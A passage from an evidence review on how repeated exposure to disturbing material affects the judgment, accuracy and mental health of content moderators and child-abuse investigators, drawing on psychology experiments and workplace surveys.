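By the next day, intrusive memories of the footage are the most obvious threat to a viewer's thinking. Clark and Mackay (2015), in *Mental Imagery and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, count the hijacking of attention as one of the five components of an intrusive memory. Such memories can disrupt concentration in people with PTSD, according to *Qualitative analysis of hotspots and intrusive memories after viewing an aversive film*. It is less clear whether a few intrusive memories would harm a healthy person's work.

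A rough calculation suggests that the direct effect of one film is small. If 5.5 intrusions were spread evenly over a week's waking hours, about two would occur during a 40-hour working week. Even if each one spoiled several decisions, those would be very few of the thousands a moderator might make. But a moderator may see more disturbing footage in a morning than these volunteers saw in total, and an average from one short film doesn't show whether intrusions accumulate across videos.

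In *Mechanisms through which sleep influences intrusive memories*, Ogden, Jobson and Drummond (2026) planned to show 114 healthy adults a trauma film, let half of them nap, and give everyone a sustained attention task that day and on each of the next five. The study could show whether people's minds wander more on days when they have more intrusive memories, but not how much the film itself impaired them, because no group watches a neutral film.

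People usually recover within a week, but they may not after heavier exposure. Clark and Mackay cite research in which people who watched more than four hours of television coverage a day in the week after the attacks of September 11, 2001, tended to have more PTSD symptoms two to three years later. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, people who followed the coverage for six hours a day reported more symptoms of acute stress two to four weeks later than people who had been directly exposed to the attack. These studies don't establish that the footage caused the symptoms, because frightened people may watch more news. They also measured symptoms rather than judgment.

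### Volunteers who could leave

The people in these experiments are unusually likely to cope. Vines recruited 131 students but analyzed only 67. She excluded 46 because of possible PTSD or bad reactions to blood, and 13 more chose to leave before seeing the photographs. Ogden and colleagues exclude anyone with a history of PTSD or with current depression, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or a sleep disorder. Gauthier and colleagues found that probable PTSD was common among moderators, so many of them might not qualify for such a study. Moderators with PTSD might also be more easily distracted. The Psychonomic Society's *Watch this … but stay calm* reports an untested suggestion that people with PTSD or anxiety would be more affected in the task with digits and photographs.

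Volunteers also know roughly what they will see. Jones told students which video they were about to watch and reminded them that they could stop at any time. Moderators know that their job involves disturbing material, but they may not know which item will contain it, and they may lose their income if they leave. Ethics rules also require researchers to avoid causing lasting psychological harm, so they can't reproduce months of exposure to the worst material online.

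These limits make the experiments likely to understate the effects on reviewers, but other features could exaggerate them. Many volunteers try to imagine themselves inside the film, whereas a moderator may deliberately stay detached. Vines or an assistant sat beside each student, ready to tell them to look at the screen if they turned away. Cuperus, Klaassen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A virtual reality paradigm as an analogue to real-life trauma* that watching a film is passive. A reviewer has to make a decision about the footage, which might give them some emotional distance or force them to study details that a volunteer could ignore.

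## Does repeated exposure change what people count as harmful?

Volunteers in most trauma film experiments watch one film, but a moderator may see similar footage every day for years and gradually stop reacting to it. Experiments on repeated exposure suggest that people judge familiar kinds of harm somewhat less severely, but the effects are either small or known to last only a few days. People's standards also shift with how often harmful items appear. The same shift occurs when people judge colored dots, so it does not require distressing content.

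### Slasher films and mock trials

For *Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Violent and Sexually Degrading Depictions of Women*, Linz, Donnerstein and Penrod (1988) had men watch either two or five films. Some men saw slasher films, which show graphic violence against women, often in sexual scenes. Others saw nonviolent pornography or nonviolent teen sex films. Later, these men and a control group of men who had seen no films watched a reenacted rape trial and judged the defendant and the alleged victim.

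Men who watched a series of slasher films became less upset by them over time. *Physiological Desensitization and Judgments About Female Victims of Violence* (Linz, Donnerstein and Adams, 1989) reports that men who saw five of these films over two weeks also noticed less violence by the last day and found the films less degrading to women. At a mock trial 48 hours after the last film, presented as an unrelated study, they expressed less sympathy for the victim than men who had seen no films. Nonviolent films had no such effect, so the cause was probably the violence rather than the sex or the hours of viewing.

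The change can wear off quickly. In *Desensitization and Resensitization to Violence Against Women*, Mullin and Linz (1995) showed people a series of sexually violent films and asked them to judge victims of domestic violence at several points afterward. Three days after the last film, viewers felt less sympathy for the victims than people who had seen none of the films, and they rated the victims' injuries as less severe. By the fifth day, the difference had disappeared. If moderators recover at the same rate, an ordinary weekend is too short for a full recovery. The effects of months of exposure might also take longer to wear off than those of a few films.

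Linz, Donnerstein and Adams used heart monitors to test whether people judge harm as less severe because their bodies have stopped reacting to it. They showed 34 men 90 minutes of slasher scenes and 29 others 90 minutes of nonviolent scenes, some exciting and some sexual. Both groups then watched two short clips in which a man attacks a woman. During the most violent part of the first clip, the slasher group's hearts beat about 72 times a minute and the other group's about 78. The slasher group also rated the women's injuries about 7% lower. But men whose heart rates stayed low judged the victims no differently from men whose heart rates rose, so weaker physical reactions don't seem to explain the lower ratings.

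Other results from this experiment don't fit a general numbness either. The slasher group felt as much sympathy for the victims as the other men did, and held the attackers more responsible. Their moods didn't worsen during the clips, but that may be because they started out more hostile, anxious and depressed than the others. Only two of the eight ratings differed reliably between the groups. The rating that changes also varies from one experiment to the next, so the effect is less convincing than a list of positive results would suggest.

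In *Comfortably Numb* (2009), Bushman and Anderson looked for a similar effect on events people believed were real. Volunteers played a violent or nonviolent video game for 20 minutes, then overheard a staged fight in which someone got hurt. Those who had played a violent game rated the fight as less serious and took longer to help. In a second study, moviegoers saw a young woman with an injured ankle struggling to pick up her crutches outside the theater. People leaving a violent film were slower to help than people leaving a nonviolent film or people about to see a violent one, so the delay can't be explained just by unhelpful people choosing violent films.

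Psychologists have long disputed whether violent entertainment changes how people behave, and these two studies can't show whether any effects last because they tested people so soon after exposure. Players of violent games were also less likely to report hearing the fight at all, which resembles a loss of sensitivity, whereas hearing it and thinking it minor looks more like a higher threshold for considering a fight serious.

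### The same wrongdoing, sixteen times

Moderators may also see the same item repeatedly because people repost it. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments in which 3,301 people judged a wrongdoing less severely after reading the same description of it several times.

Pillai, Fazio and Effron, in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, tested whether this happens in daily life. For 15 days, they texted 607 American adults five news headlines a day about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. Participants earned five cents for each reply saying how interesting they found the headline. The researchers repeated eight false headlines, so that each person saw them two, four, eight or 16 times, including once in a final survey. In that survey, people rated these headlines and eight new false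 ones from 0 to 100.

On average, participants rated the repeated wrongdoings 79.40 for unethicality and the new ones 80.85, a very small difference. The effect size, dz, was 0.12. This is the average difference divided by how much the difference varied between people. If the differences followed a bell curve, about 55% of people would judge the repeated wrongdoings more leniently and 45% more harshly. The effect was about twice as large in earlier laboratory experiments with similar headlines. A shift as small as 1.45 points would almost never change the answer of a moderator applying a clear rule, but it could tip a borderline case.

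Further repetitions had less and less effect. Each doubling of views lowered the rating by about 0.55 points, so someone who had seen a headline 16 times would rate it roughly 2.2 points lower than someone seeing it for the first time. If the pattern held far beyond the 16 views that Pillai and colleagues tested, a thousand views would lower the rating by only 5.5 points.

Fading anger is the most likely explanation. People felt less angry about wrongdoings they had encountered repeatedly, and the less angry they felt, the less unethical they judged those wrongdoings to be. The repeated wrongdoings also seemed less unusual, which explained a smaller part of the effect. But Pillai and colleagues measured anger and moral judgment in the same survey, so they can't prove that one caused the other.

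Hearing about a wrongdoing many times could also make people condemn it more, because it seems notorious. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, tested both possibilities in five experiments with 3,939 people, who saw each repeated wrongdoing reported by several news outlets or shared by several individuals. Repetition usually still lowered condemnation. But when Brady and Effron added that each repeated story had drawn more than a million negative reactions, people still felt less strongly about the wrongdoing but didn't condemn it less. Showing moderators how many users have reported a post might therefore offset some of the leniency, but it could also make them follow the crowd.

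The table compares the text-message experiment with two others from the supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation*.

| How people saw the wrongdoing repeated | People | New | Repeated | Effect size (dz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text messages over 15 days | 607 | 80.85 | 79.40 | 0.12 |
| Headlines from different news outlets | 1,003 | 70.52 | 68.65 | 0.11 |
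| The same headline from different social media users | 807 | 75.67 | 72.58 | 0.15 |

In the last of these experiments, Brady and Effron told some people to imagine that anyone on social media could see their ratings. They expected this to weaken the effect, but it didn't. Making reviewers more accountable may not help much either, although imagining an audience is very different from answering to a manager.

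### Moderators who start to believe what they read

The participants in the text-message experiment also rated the repeated headlines as more truthful than the new ones, at 51.12 compared with 47.33. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and it was more than twice as large as the change in moral judgment.

Professional moderators are also more likely to believe claims they have seen before. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested 199 employees of the moderation company TaskUs, mostly in India and the Philippines, during their shifts. The moderators rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. Later in the same session, after some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones. They judged 48.5% of the headlines they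 had read once before to be true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones.

Because this experiment used both true and false headlines, it can separate the decision threshold from sensitivity. Repetition raised the ratings of true and false headlines by about the same amount. The moderators therefore seem to have needed less evidence to call a familiar headline true, while remaining about as good at telling true headlines from false ones. A moderator who removes false claims would then miss more of them.

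Lin and colleagues then tested a remedy on 239 other moderators, some of whom rated the first 16 headlines for accuracy instead of interest. Among those who rated interest, repetition raised the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 0.09 on a six-point scale. Judging accuracy from the start lowered this effect by 0.15, enough to eliminate it. The same thing happened in larger samples of the Indian and Philippine public.

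A general warning seems to help less. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* pooled experiments and found that telling people some statements might be false made no reliable difference, whether the warning came before the first reading or before the test. People may need to judge each claim as they read it. Moderators who check facts presumably do this already, but a moderator looking for threats has no reason to ask whether a post's claims are true. Lin and colleagues suggest occasionally asking such moderators about accuracy. Their experiments do not show whether asking a similar question, such as how badly a victim is hurt, would keep judgments of harm steady.

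### When harmful items become rare

A reviewer's standards can also shift because the mix of items changes. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 48 students 800 computer-generated faces, one at a time, and asked whether each person was a threat. At first, half the faces came from the threatening end of the range. For some students, the share then fell to 6%, and they began to see threats in faces they would earlier have judged harmless. Students who kept seeing equal numbers of both kinds didn't change their standards.

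In a similar experiment, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it is a natural remedy for itching. Students judging whether dots were blue or purple likewise called more of the ambiguous dots blue when blue dots became rare. They did so even when researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or told them to be consistent and paid them for it.

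When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, students called fewer of the dots between blue and purple blue. By analogy, a moderator whose queue fills with killings might come to see an ordinary street fight as too mild to remove. That would look like desensitization, but it could happen to someone who still found every video upsetting. Levari and colleagues tested the effect of increased frequency only with dots, so it is less certain for judgments of harm.

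Yet many other experiments have found that people are less willing to report a target when targets are rare. *How one block of trials influences the next* calls this the classic low prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets but usually raise fewer false alarms. In one experiment, people searching simulated airport X-rays missed far more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%.

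Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced much of the conflict to whether people are told when they are wrong. They asked 51 people to judge the colored dots twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without. When blue dots became rare, people called more dots blue without feedback, as in the earlier experiments, but fewer with it. Sensitivity hardly changed in either case.

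The reviewer who catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones illustrates why. In a queue of 200 items, half of them harmful, this reviewer misses ten harmful items, wrongly flags ten harmless ones, and flags 100 in total. If only 20 are harmful, the reviewer misses two and wrongly flags 18. With feedback, the reviewer learns that nearly all their mistakes are false alarms and starts flagging fewer items. Without feedback, the reviewer notices only that they now flag 36 items instead of 100. They may suspect they have become too lenient and start flagging more.

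Becoming more reluctant to flag can be reasonable. This reviewer could cut total errors from 20 to about ten by choosing the threshold that minimizes them, but would then miss about seven of the 20 harmful items instead of two. That could be a bad trade if the harmful items show children in danger.

The widening of standards seems weaker in more realistic tasks. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 people with relevant professional experience, mostly medical technologists, to spot abnormal blood cells that can be a sign of leukemia. When the share of these cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became stricter if they had feedback, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group's threshold moved reliably.

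Results for social judgments are also mixed. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports an experiment in which people counted more conditions as mental illness when clear symptoms became rare, but the effects were small. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor cite studies in which people's standards widened for women's body size but not for men's. They also trained a simple neural network to sort items into two categories. When one category became rare, the network assigned more of the doubtful items to the common category, the opposite of what people do without feedback. If larger classifiers behave the same way, a company that compares its reviewers with an automated filter might find that they disagree more when the mix of posts changes, even if no reviewer is distressed.

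Lyu, Levari and colleagues suggest mixing a few cases with known answers into experts' work and giving immediate feedback on them. They note that this partial feedback might work less well than feedback on every case. Feedback could also overcorrect, since complete feedback made people too reluctant to report rare targets rather than too eager.

### Numb or steady?

The evidence weakly favors a raised threshold over a loss of sensitivity. People who had watched violent films rated injuries as less severe, as we would expect if they had come to need more evidence of harm. However, the clips that Linz, Donnerstein and Adams used all showed a woman under attack, and the headlines that Pillai and colleagues used all described wrongdoing. We therefore can't count how often people saw harm where there was none, which we would need to know to tell the two explanations apart. The study of moderators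 judging headlines separates threshold from sensitivity most clearly, but the moderators were judging truth rather than harm.

A higher threshold can also come from a contrast effect, in which extreme material makes other items in the queue seem milder, or possibly from trauma, since traumatized child protection workers have also given lower risk ratings. A company could try to tell desensitization from a contrast effect by moving reviewers to a milder queue for a day. Their standards should adjust within a few hundred items if they had been comparing each item with the ones before it, but the change should take days to fade if they had become desensitized, as it did after the violent films.

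Desensitization might even improve a reviewer's judgment. The slasher group gave lower injury ratings than the other men, but Linz, Donnerstein and Adams had no medical assessment to show which ratings were right. Someone seeing such violence for the first time may overestimate the injuries. Esterman and colleagues found that unpleasant photographs cause errors while they are on the screen, so a reviewer who no longer reacts to blood may have more attention left for the caption that explains the video. But that reviewer may also look less closely and miss things, like the players who failed to notice a fight. Desensitization may also be limited to familiar material, since the police staff interviewed by Denk-Florea and colleagues reacted strongly again when the content was new.

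A company could find out which effect is larger by comparing the sensitivity and thresholds of new and experienced reviewers on the same mix of items. A panel working without time pressure would first agree on the correct answers. A fair test would have to account for experienced reviewers knowing the rules better, and for the people who left because they found the work unbearable.

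## How does the work affect content moderators and their accuracy?

Outside researchers have mostly asked moderators how they feel. They have found a lot of distress but disagree about how much comes from the material and how much from the workplace. Much less is known about moderators' mistakes, and no published study appears to link their symptoms, or what they have recently seen, to the measured accuracy of their decisions. Companies could easily compare the accuracy of new and experienced moderators, because many already audit moderators' decisions.

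### Fifteen seconds a video

Moderators work through a queue in which each decision brings up the next item. Gonzalez and Matias (2025), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, cite reports of daily quotas between 100 and 1,000 items. Moderators on one platform had to review 900 videos a day at 15 seconds each, and those on another had 55 seconds for each report.

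Companies may also expect moderators to be accurate at least 95% of the time. According to The Psychologist's *Invisible workers, hidden dangers*, "accurate" means agreeing with a manager or another quality assessor. At 1,000 items a shift, a moderator who just meets this target gets 50 decisions wrong. Many moderators judge posts in a language that isn't their first, under policies that can change without warning.

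Some employers also track how much of the shift a moderator spends using the system. For *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people in Africa who had moderated for Meta or TikTok. One described finishing an hour's videos early and then refreshing an empty queue to keep their recorded time in the system high.

These demands would be stressful even if the posts were harmless. *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (Spence and Bifulco, 2023) interviewed 11 moderators who reviewed child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and many mentioned quotas as an extra pressure. One recalled a manager complaining about a missed quota and thought the manager should try watching the material.

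### How many moderators are distressed?

Three of the main surveys used the CORE-10, a ten-question survey of anxiety, depression, trauma and daily functioning over the past week. Scores run from 0 to 40, and higher scores mean more distress. Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, recruited moderators through social media and professional networks. Unhappy moderators may be especially keen to answer such a survey, so Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated it at a single entertainment company, where 160 of about 200 moderators took part. Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed current and former moderators across Africa.

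Gauthier and colleagues instead used separate questionnaires for PTSD and depression. They surveyed 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They also compared 19 American moderators with 26 Americans who labeled data or provided technical support and didn't expect to see disturbing material.

| Survey | Moderators | Share above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Spence and colleagues | 188, mostly in Europe | 35% moderate to severe distress |
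| Spence and DeMarco | 160, mostly in Asia and North America | 24% moderate to severe distress |
| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134, from 12 African countries | 55% moderate-to-severe or severe distress |
| Gauthier and colleagues, abroad | 166 | 26% probable PTSD, 49% probable depression |
| Gauthier and colleagues, United States | 19 | 26% probable PTSD, 42% probable depression |

A high score on a PTSD questionnaire does not establish that a moderator has the disorder. Five of the 19 American moderators scored above the cutoff for probable PTSD, but trained interviewers assessed all 19 and found that only one had it at the time. About 15% of the comparison workers also scored above the cutoff, although only one of the 26 had seen anything at work that could count as a trauma. Gonzalez and Matias note that researchers have done little to check such questionnaires in many of the regions where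 moderators work.

In interviews, the moderators scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than the comparison workers on PTSD symptom severity. However, the interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, which meant all of the moderators and one comparison worker. The other 25 comparison workers seem to have received a zero automatically, so the gap in scores exaggerates the difference in symptoms.

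The evidence on depression is more convincing. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the comparison workers. Eleven of the 19 moderators had experienced major depression at some point, compared with seven of the 26 comparison workers, though some of those episodes may have come before the job. Three months later, the two groups no longer differed reliably in current depression.

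The African moderators were the most distressed. They averaged 21.9 on the CORE-10, about twice the average of 10.7 at the company that Spence and DeMarco studied. Recruitment may explain part of the gap, because Abdelkadir and colleagues advertised in online groups for moderators, and 83 of the 134 participants had already left the job. Among those who had worked on TikTok, former moderators averaged 21.1 and current ones 17.2. But 17.2 is still well above 10.7, so the number of former moderators can't explain the whole gap.

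### The content or the workplace?

Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing content every day were more distressed than those who saw it less often. They scored 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than moderators who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it more rarely. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose-response effect, in which distress rises with exposure. But the increase seems to come mainly with daily exposure, since moderators who saw such content weekly or monthly were hardly more distressed than those who rarely saw it. Even so, 16 of the 46 moderators who reported daily exposure had healthy or low scores.

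Gauthier and colleagues found that hours of exposure mattered little. Among the moderators abroad, those one standard deviation above average in daily hours of distressing content scored only about 0.1 standard deviations higher for PTSD or depression, a difference that could easily be due to chance. PTSD symptoms were predicted much better by negative thoughts about oneself and the world (0.67), distress about intrusive memories (0.49), avoidant coping, such as denial or drinking (0.31), and ongoing stress (0.27). A poor workplace culture was associated with more depression but did not reliably predict PTSD symptoms.

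These findings conflict less than they seem to. Spence and DeMarco compared people who saw distressing material daily with people who seldom saw it. Most of the moderators in the other study reviewed it for about four hours a day or less, probably because their employers limited their hours, so their exposure varied less. Similarly, comparing people who smoke 15 cigarettes a day with people who smoke 20 would reveal little about the dangers of smoking.

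The analysis by Gauthier and colleagues could also hide an effect of exposure. They held intrusive memories constant when they tested the effect of hours, but trauma film experiments show that disturbing footage causes such memories. If exposure leads to PTSD partly through intrusive memories, holding them constant removes that part of the effect from the estimate.

The result for negative thoughts may be inflated. The questionnaire measures how often people have thoughts such as "I'm a loser." Having such thoughts is close to a symptom of depression, so the answers would be expected to predict depression. Negative thoughts also predicted symptoms three months later, but the researchers don't appear to have adjusted for people's initial symptoms. Microsoft funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

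Spence and DeMarco measured exposure by asking moderators how often they saw distressing content. This measure also has a weakness, because someone who is already distressed may count more content as distressing.

The earlier survey by Spence and colleagues gives some support to both sides. Daily exposure predicted distress at first, but no longer did so reliably once the researchers accounted for whether moderators had supportive colleagues, received feedback on how their work helped users, and felt guilty about taking breaks. They conclude that a good working environment can protect moderators, but acknowledge that trouble disengaging from work may be a symptom of distress rather than a cause. If so, adjusting for guilt about breaks could make exposure look less important than it is.

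Among the African moderators, exposure still predicted distress after Abdelkadir and colleagues adjusted for time in the job, platform, current employment and other factors. Each step on a seven-point scale, from rare exposure to exposure several times a day, added 0.9 points to the CORE-10 score. Moving from the bottom to the top would therefore add about 5.4 points, less than half of the 11-point gap between these moderators and those at the entertainment company. The comparison is rough because the groups are very different, but it suggests that something besides exposure made the African moderators worse off.

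In interviews, moderators said that expired work permits left them afraid of the police, and that the company gave some colleagues two days' notice that it would not renew their contracts. They also said that workplace counselors passed on private conversations to managers.

The material and the workplace probably both cause distress. To find out how much each contributes, researchers would need to follow people from before they start the job, or assign them different hours and conditions at random.

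### Do distressed moderators make more mistakes?

Quotas make it harder to tell whether distress causes moderators to make more mistakes, because the time pressure could cause both.

*Perspectives on Content Severity among Content Moderation Team Members* (Savio, 2023) collected the views of 34 moderators and 166 support staff, such as team leaders and mental health workers. Most thought that moderately severe content harmed wellbeing and accuracy more than graphic content did, largely because companies offered less support to the people who reviewed it. TaskUs, the moderation company where Savio works, adds that moderators often have to rush through ambiguous posts, which can lower their accuracy scores. Some moderators prefer graphic posts because they are easier to classify.

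TaskUs benefits if its clients believe that graphic content does little damage when a company provides good support. The study also recorded opinions about accuracy, but nobody compared them with actual decisions. Still, ambiguous posts plausibly cause more mistakes. If they do, a simple comparison of accuracy on graphic and milder queues would be misleading. Moderators might score higher on the graphic queue because its items are easier, even if the footage was impairing them.

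Other interviews suggest several ways the work could affect moderators' decisions. One moderator told Spence and Bifulco about being too tired to stay awake at work after starting the job, which would presumably lower sensitivity. Another felt a duty to the children in the material, so looked at it for longer than necessary. That might make decisions more accurate but also harm the moderator more. A third coped by thinking of the material as something like a TV series, which might help a moderator concentrate or make real abuse seem less serious.

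The decision threshold could move in either direction. Spence and Bifulco quote a hate speech moderator from another study who began scanning the bodies of tattooed white men for hate symbols in public. If this habit carried over to work, it could lower the threshold and produce more false alarms. By contrast, a former Meta moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that terrible things had come to seem normal, which might raise the threshold. Neither moderator was describing decisions at work, so both effects on the threshold are guesses.

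Two larger studies from TaskUs followed moderators over time but didn't report their accuracy. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, tracked the wellbeing of 311 moderators in a resilience program. de Villa, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener*, tested whether a hiring questionnaire predicted the later wellbeing of 336 moderators. With each moderator's consent, they matched the person's hiring answers to later surveys. A company could match wellbeing surveys to audit results in the same way, which would be the most direct test of whether distressed moderators make more mistakes.

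An experiment could separate the effect of recent exposure from the effects of quotas and personality. In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook and Cai (2022) had more than 300 experienced moderators decide whether 200 invented text posts were acceptable, to test whether pleasant pictures during breaks reduced stress. Researchers could adapt this design by showing half the moderators disturbing posts first, then giving everyone the same set of posts with agreed answers. Lin and colleagues' experiment on repeated headlines measured moderators' judgments against correct answers, but it tested the effect of familiarity rather than distress.

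Gauthier and colleagues suggest that slower reactions and reduced efficiency could be warning signs of stress in moderators. This is reasonable, but it assumes a link between stress and performance that still needs testing in this job.

### Why a 95% score proves little

A moderator's accuracy score measures agreement with an assessor who applies the company's policy, so a company can't cite 95% accuracy as proof that its moderators aren't badly impaired. If the assessor has spent years looking at the same material, both people's thresholds may have risen together, and they would still agree. The score could also fall for reasons unrelated to impairment, such as a new policy that moderators haven't yet learned.

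A high score is also easy to reach when few items break the rules. If 5% of a queue is harmful, a moderator who approves everything will be right 95% of the time. Queues of flagged posts usually contain more harmful items than that, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Small audits can't reliably detect small changes in accuracy. Suppose a company checks 100 of a moderator's decisions each week. A moderator whose true accuracy is 95% will usually score between 91% and 99% because of chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 93%, the company would need to check about 2,200 decisions before the fall and 2,200 after it.

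Finally, the moderators who struggle most may have already left. One moderator told Spence and Bifulco that turnover was higher among those who reviewed the most disturbing content, and new moderators generally seemed either to adjust or to leave. If eight people on a team of ten are 95% accurate and the other two have fallen to 85%, the team's average is 93%. If those two quit, the average returns to 95% even though nobody's accuracy has improved.

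Departures make wellbeing surveys hard to interpret too. Savio and colleagues found that moderators' average secondary traumatic stress stayed close to 21, on a scale from 10 to 50, as they gained experience. But only 131 of the 311 moderators had a third measurement, and the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had quit. De Villa and colleagues found that moderators with longer service reported less secondary traumatic stress. This could mean that people adapt, that the company's support helps or that the most distressed people leave. A company could learn more by keeping the audit results of moderators who resign and checking whether their accuracy fell before they left.

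## Do investigators of child abuse material work less well when traumatized?

Police staff who examine child sexual abuse material decide which files are illegal, and courts rely on their decisions. Roughly a quarter of these staff report severe symptoms of trauma or burnout. Such symptoms could plausibly cause mistakes, but researchers have mostly asked investigators how they feel. No published study appears to have compared investigators' symptoms with how accurately they classify files.

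### From a seized phone to a legal category

British police analysts classify by hand every file on a seized device that isn't already in the national Child Abuse Image Database. According to *An exploration of the personal experiences of digital forensics analysts* (Strickland, Kloess and Larkin, 2023), the analyst decides whether the image shows a child and whether it is indecent and therefore illegal. Indecent images then go into one of three categories: A for penetrative sexual activity, B for other sexual activity and C for erotic posing.

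In the United States, forensic examiners search devices, while investigators run the case and may meet the victim or the suspect, though many people do both jobs. *Assessing the Psychological Well-being and Coping Mechanisms of Law Enforcement Investigators* (Seigfried-Spellar, 2017) explains why details such as age matter. In Indiana, for example, possessing an image is a more serious crime if the child is under 12, so an examiner who mistook an 11-year-old for a 13-year-old could affect the charge. Examiners also look for known victims, who have a right to be notified of federal cases that involve their images.

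Missing one image among thousands will rarely change a verdict, but it could matter far more to a child the police haven't yet identified, if it is the only picture of them.

Because of image generators, investigators now also have to consider whether the child in an image exists. *Forensic Focus International Well-Being Study 2026 Report* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) surveyed 179 digital forensic investigators from several countries. Of those who answered, 63% worried at least occasionally about mistaking a real victim for an AI-generated one. One said they would struggle to live with themselves if they missed a victim who then came to harm. Another wondered whether police were wasting resources looking for a child who didn't exist. The first worry might make an examiner more likely to treat a doubtful image as real, and the second might make them less likely to. But the survey didn't measure how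 often investigators made these mistakes, which could be rare even among people who worry about them a lot.

### How often do analysts agree?

Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2021), in *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material*, had five analysts from one British police unit classify the same 100 images. The analysts agreed very well on the legal classification but only moderately to well on age. In interviews, they said the context of images was ambiguous. An analyst may, for instance, have a single picture and no way of knowing why someone took it.

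Rested, healthy analysts could still disagree about whether someone is 17 or 18 because the picture doesn't contain enough information to settle it, so distress isn't needed to explain disagreements about age.

Agreement among the analysts doesn't prove that they were right, because their thresholds could have shifted together, as a moderator's and an assessor's might. Five analysts are also too few to usefully compare distressed analysts with healthy ones. A better test would use images of victims whom police have since identified, because their true ages are often known. Researchers could then see whether analysts with more symptoms made larger errors, or whether the same analyst did worse after a more distressing month.

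### How common is secondary traumatic stress?

Four American surveys offer rough evidence on this question. Perez, Jones and colleagues (2010), in *Secondary Traumatic Stress and Burnout among Law Enforcement Investigators*, studied 28 of the 33 eligible staff at one federal agency. These investigators searched electronic files for seven or eight hours a day, and those on CSAM cases saw at least 25,000 disturbing images a year. The other three surveys are Brady's *Crimes Against Caring* (2017), Seigfried-Spellar's survey, and Mitchell Lema, O'Brien and colleagues' *A Study of Trauma and Resiliency among Forensic Examiners Investigating Child Pornography* (2024, funded by the US Department of Justice). All three recruited mainly through the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, a national network of police units.

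| Survey | Staff | Share with high symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | 28 | 18% high secondary traumatic stress, another 18% moderate |
| Brady | 433 | Nearly 25% high secondary traumatic stress and burnout |
| Seigfried-Spellar | 129 | 29% above a cutoff for PTSD symptoms |
| Mitchell Lema and colleagues | 528 | 22% in groups with high levels of symptoms |

The questionnaires and cutoffs differ, so the similarity of these figures is partly luck, but they fit the wider literature. Lundmark, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Wellbeing Among Police Personnel Investigating Online Child Sexual Abuse*, reviewed 33 studies and concluded that about 20% to 30% of these staff have high levels of symptoms, while most are not severely affected. In one Australian study they cite, 30 of 32 investigators said the work had not substantially harmed their wellbeing. Easton, Synnott and colleagues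 (2025), in *Coping with the toll of child sexual abuse investigations*, found that most of the 68 British police staff they studied had low to moderate symptoms, while a considerable minority had severe ones.

In Seigfried-Spellar's survey, people who worked as both investigator and examiner seemed to fare worst. Of these 38 people, 42% scored above the cutoff, compared with 30% of the 20 who were only examiners and 22% of the 71 who were only investigators. She suggests that it is harder for people to distance themselves emotionally from the images after meeting those involved. However, she used a significance threshold of 10% rather than the usual 5%, and this difference only just met it.

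The amount of material people viewed was a poor guide to their symptoms. About 17% of the staff surveyed by Mitchell Lema and colleagues saw 10,000 or more still images in a typical month, but their symptoms were not reliably worse than those of other staff. The researchers also tested 12 types of content against three measures of mental health and wellbeing. The only reliable link was between violent material and PTSD symptoms, and it was weak (0.09, on a scale where 1 is a perfect link). Even this link is uncertain, because we would expect one or two of the 36 comparisons to pass the usual test for statistical significance by chance.

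### Is the backlog worse than the images?

Many investigators find the quantity of work more stressful than its content. In Gullon-Scott's survey, 49% rated their case backlog as very or extremely stressful, and 50% rated deadlines that way, compared with 36% for exposure to CSAM. More investigators complained about poor management support or outdated technology than about exposure. Mitchell Lema and colleagues asked 209 task-force commanders and staff at partner agencies about their biggest problems. The most common answer was the volume of material and cases, which 42% called a very big problem.

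These averages include many people who see little distressing material. In Gullon-Scott's survey, 45% saw it for five hours a week or less, so it isn't surprising that deadlines bothered them more. By contrast, Perez and colleagues studied federal investigators who did this work full-time, and 46% named the images as the hardest part of the job, while 32% named workload or management. With only 28 people, that gap could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the images matter less for everyone.

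The two sources of stress are also hard to separate, because much of the backlog is CSAM, and investigators who clear it faster see more abuse in less time. One investigator told Gullon-Scott that these cases were relentless and that the team could not spare anyone to take a break from them.

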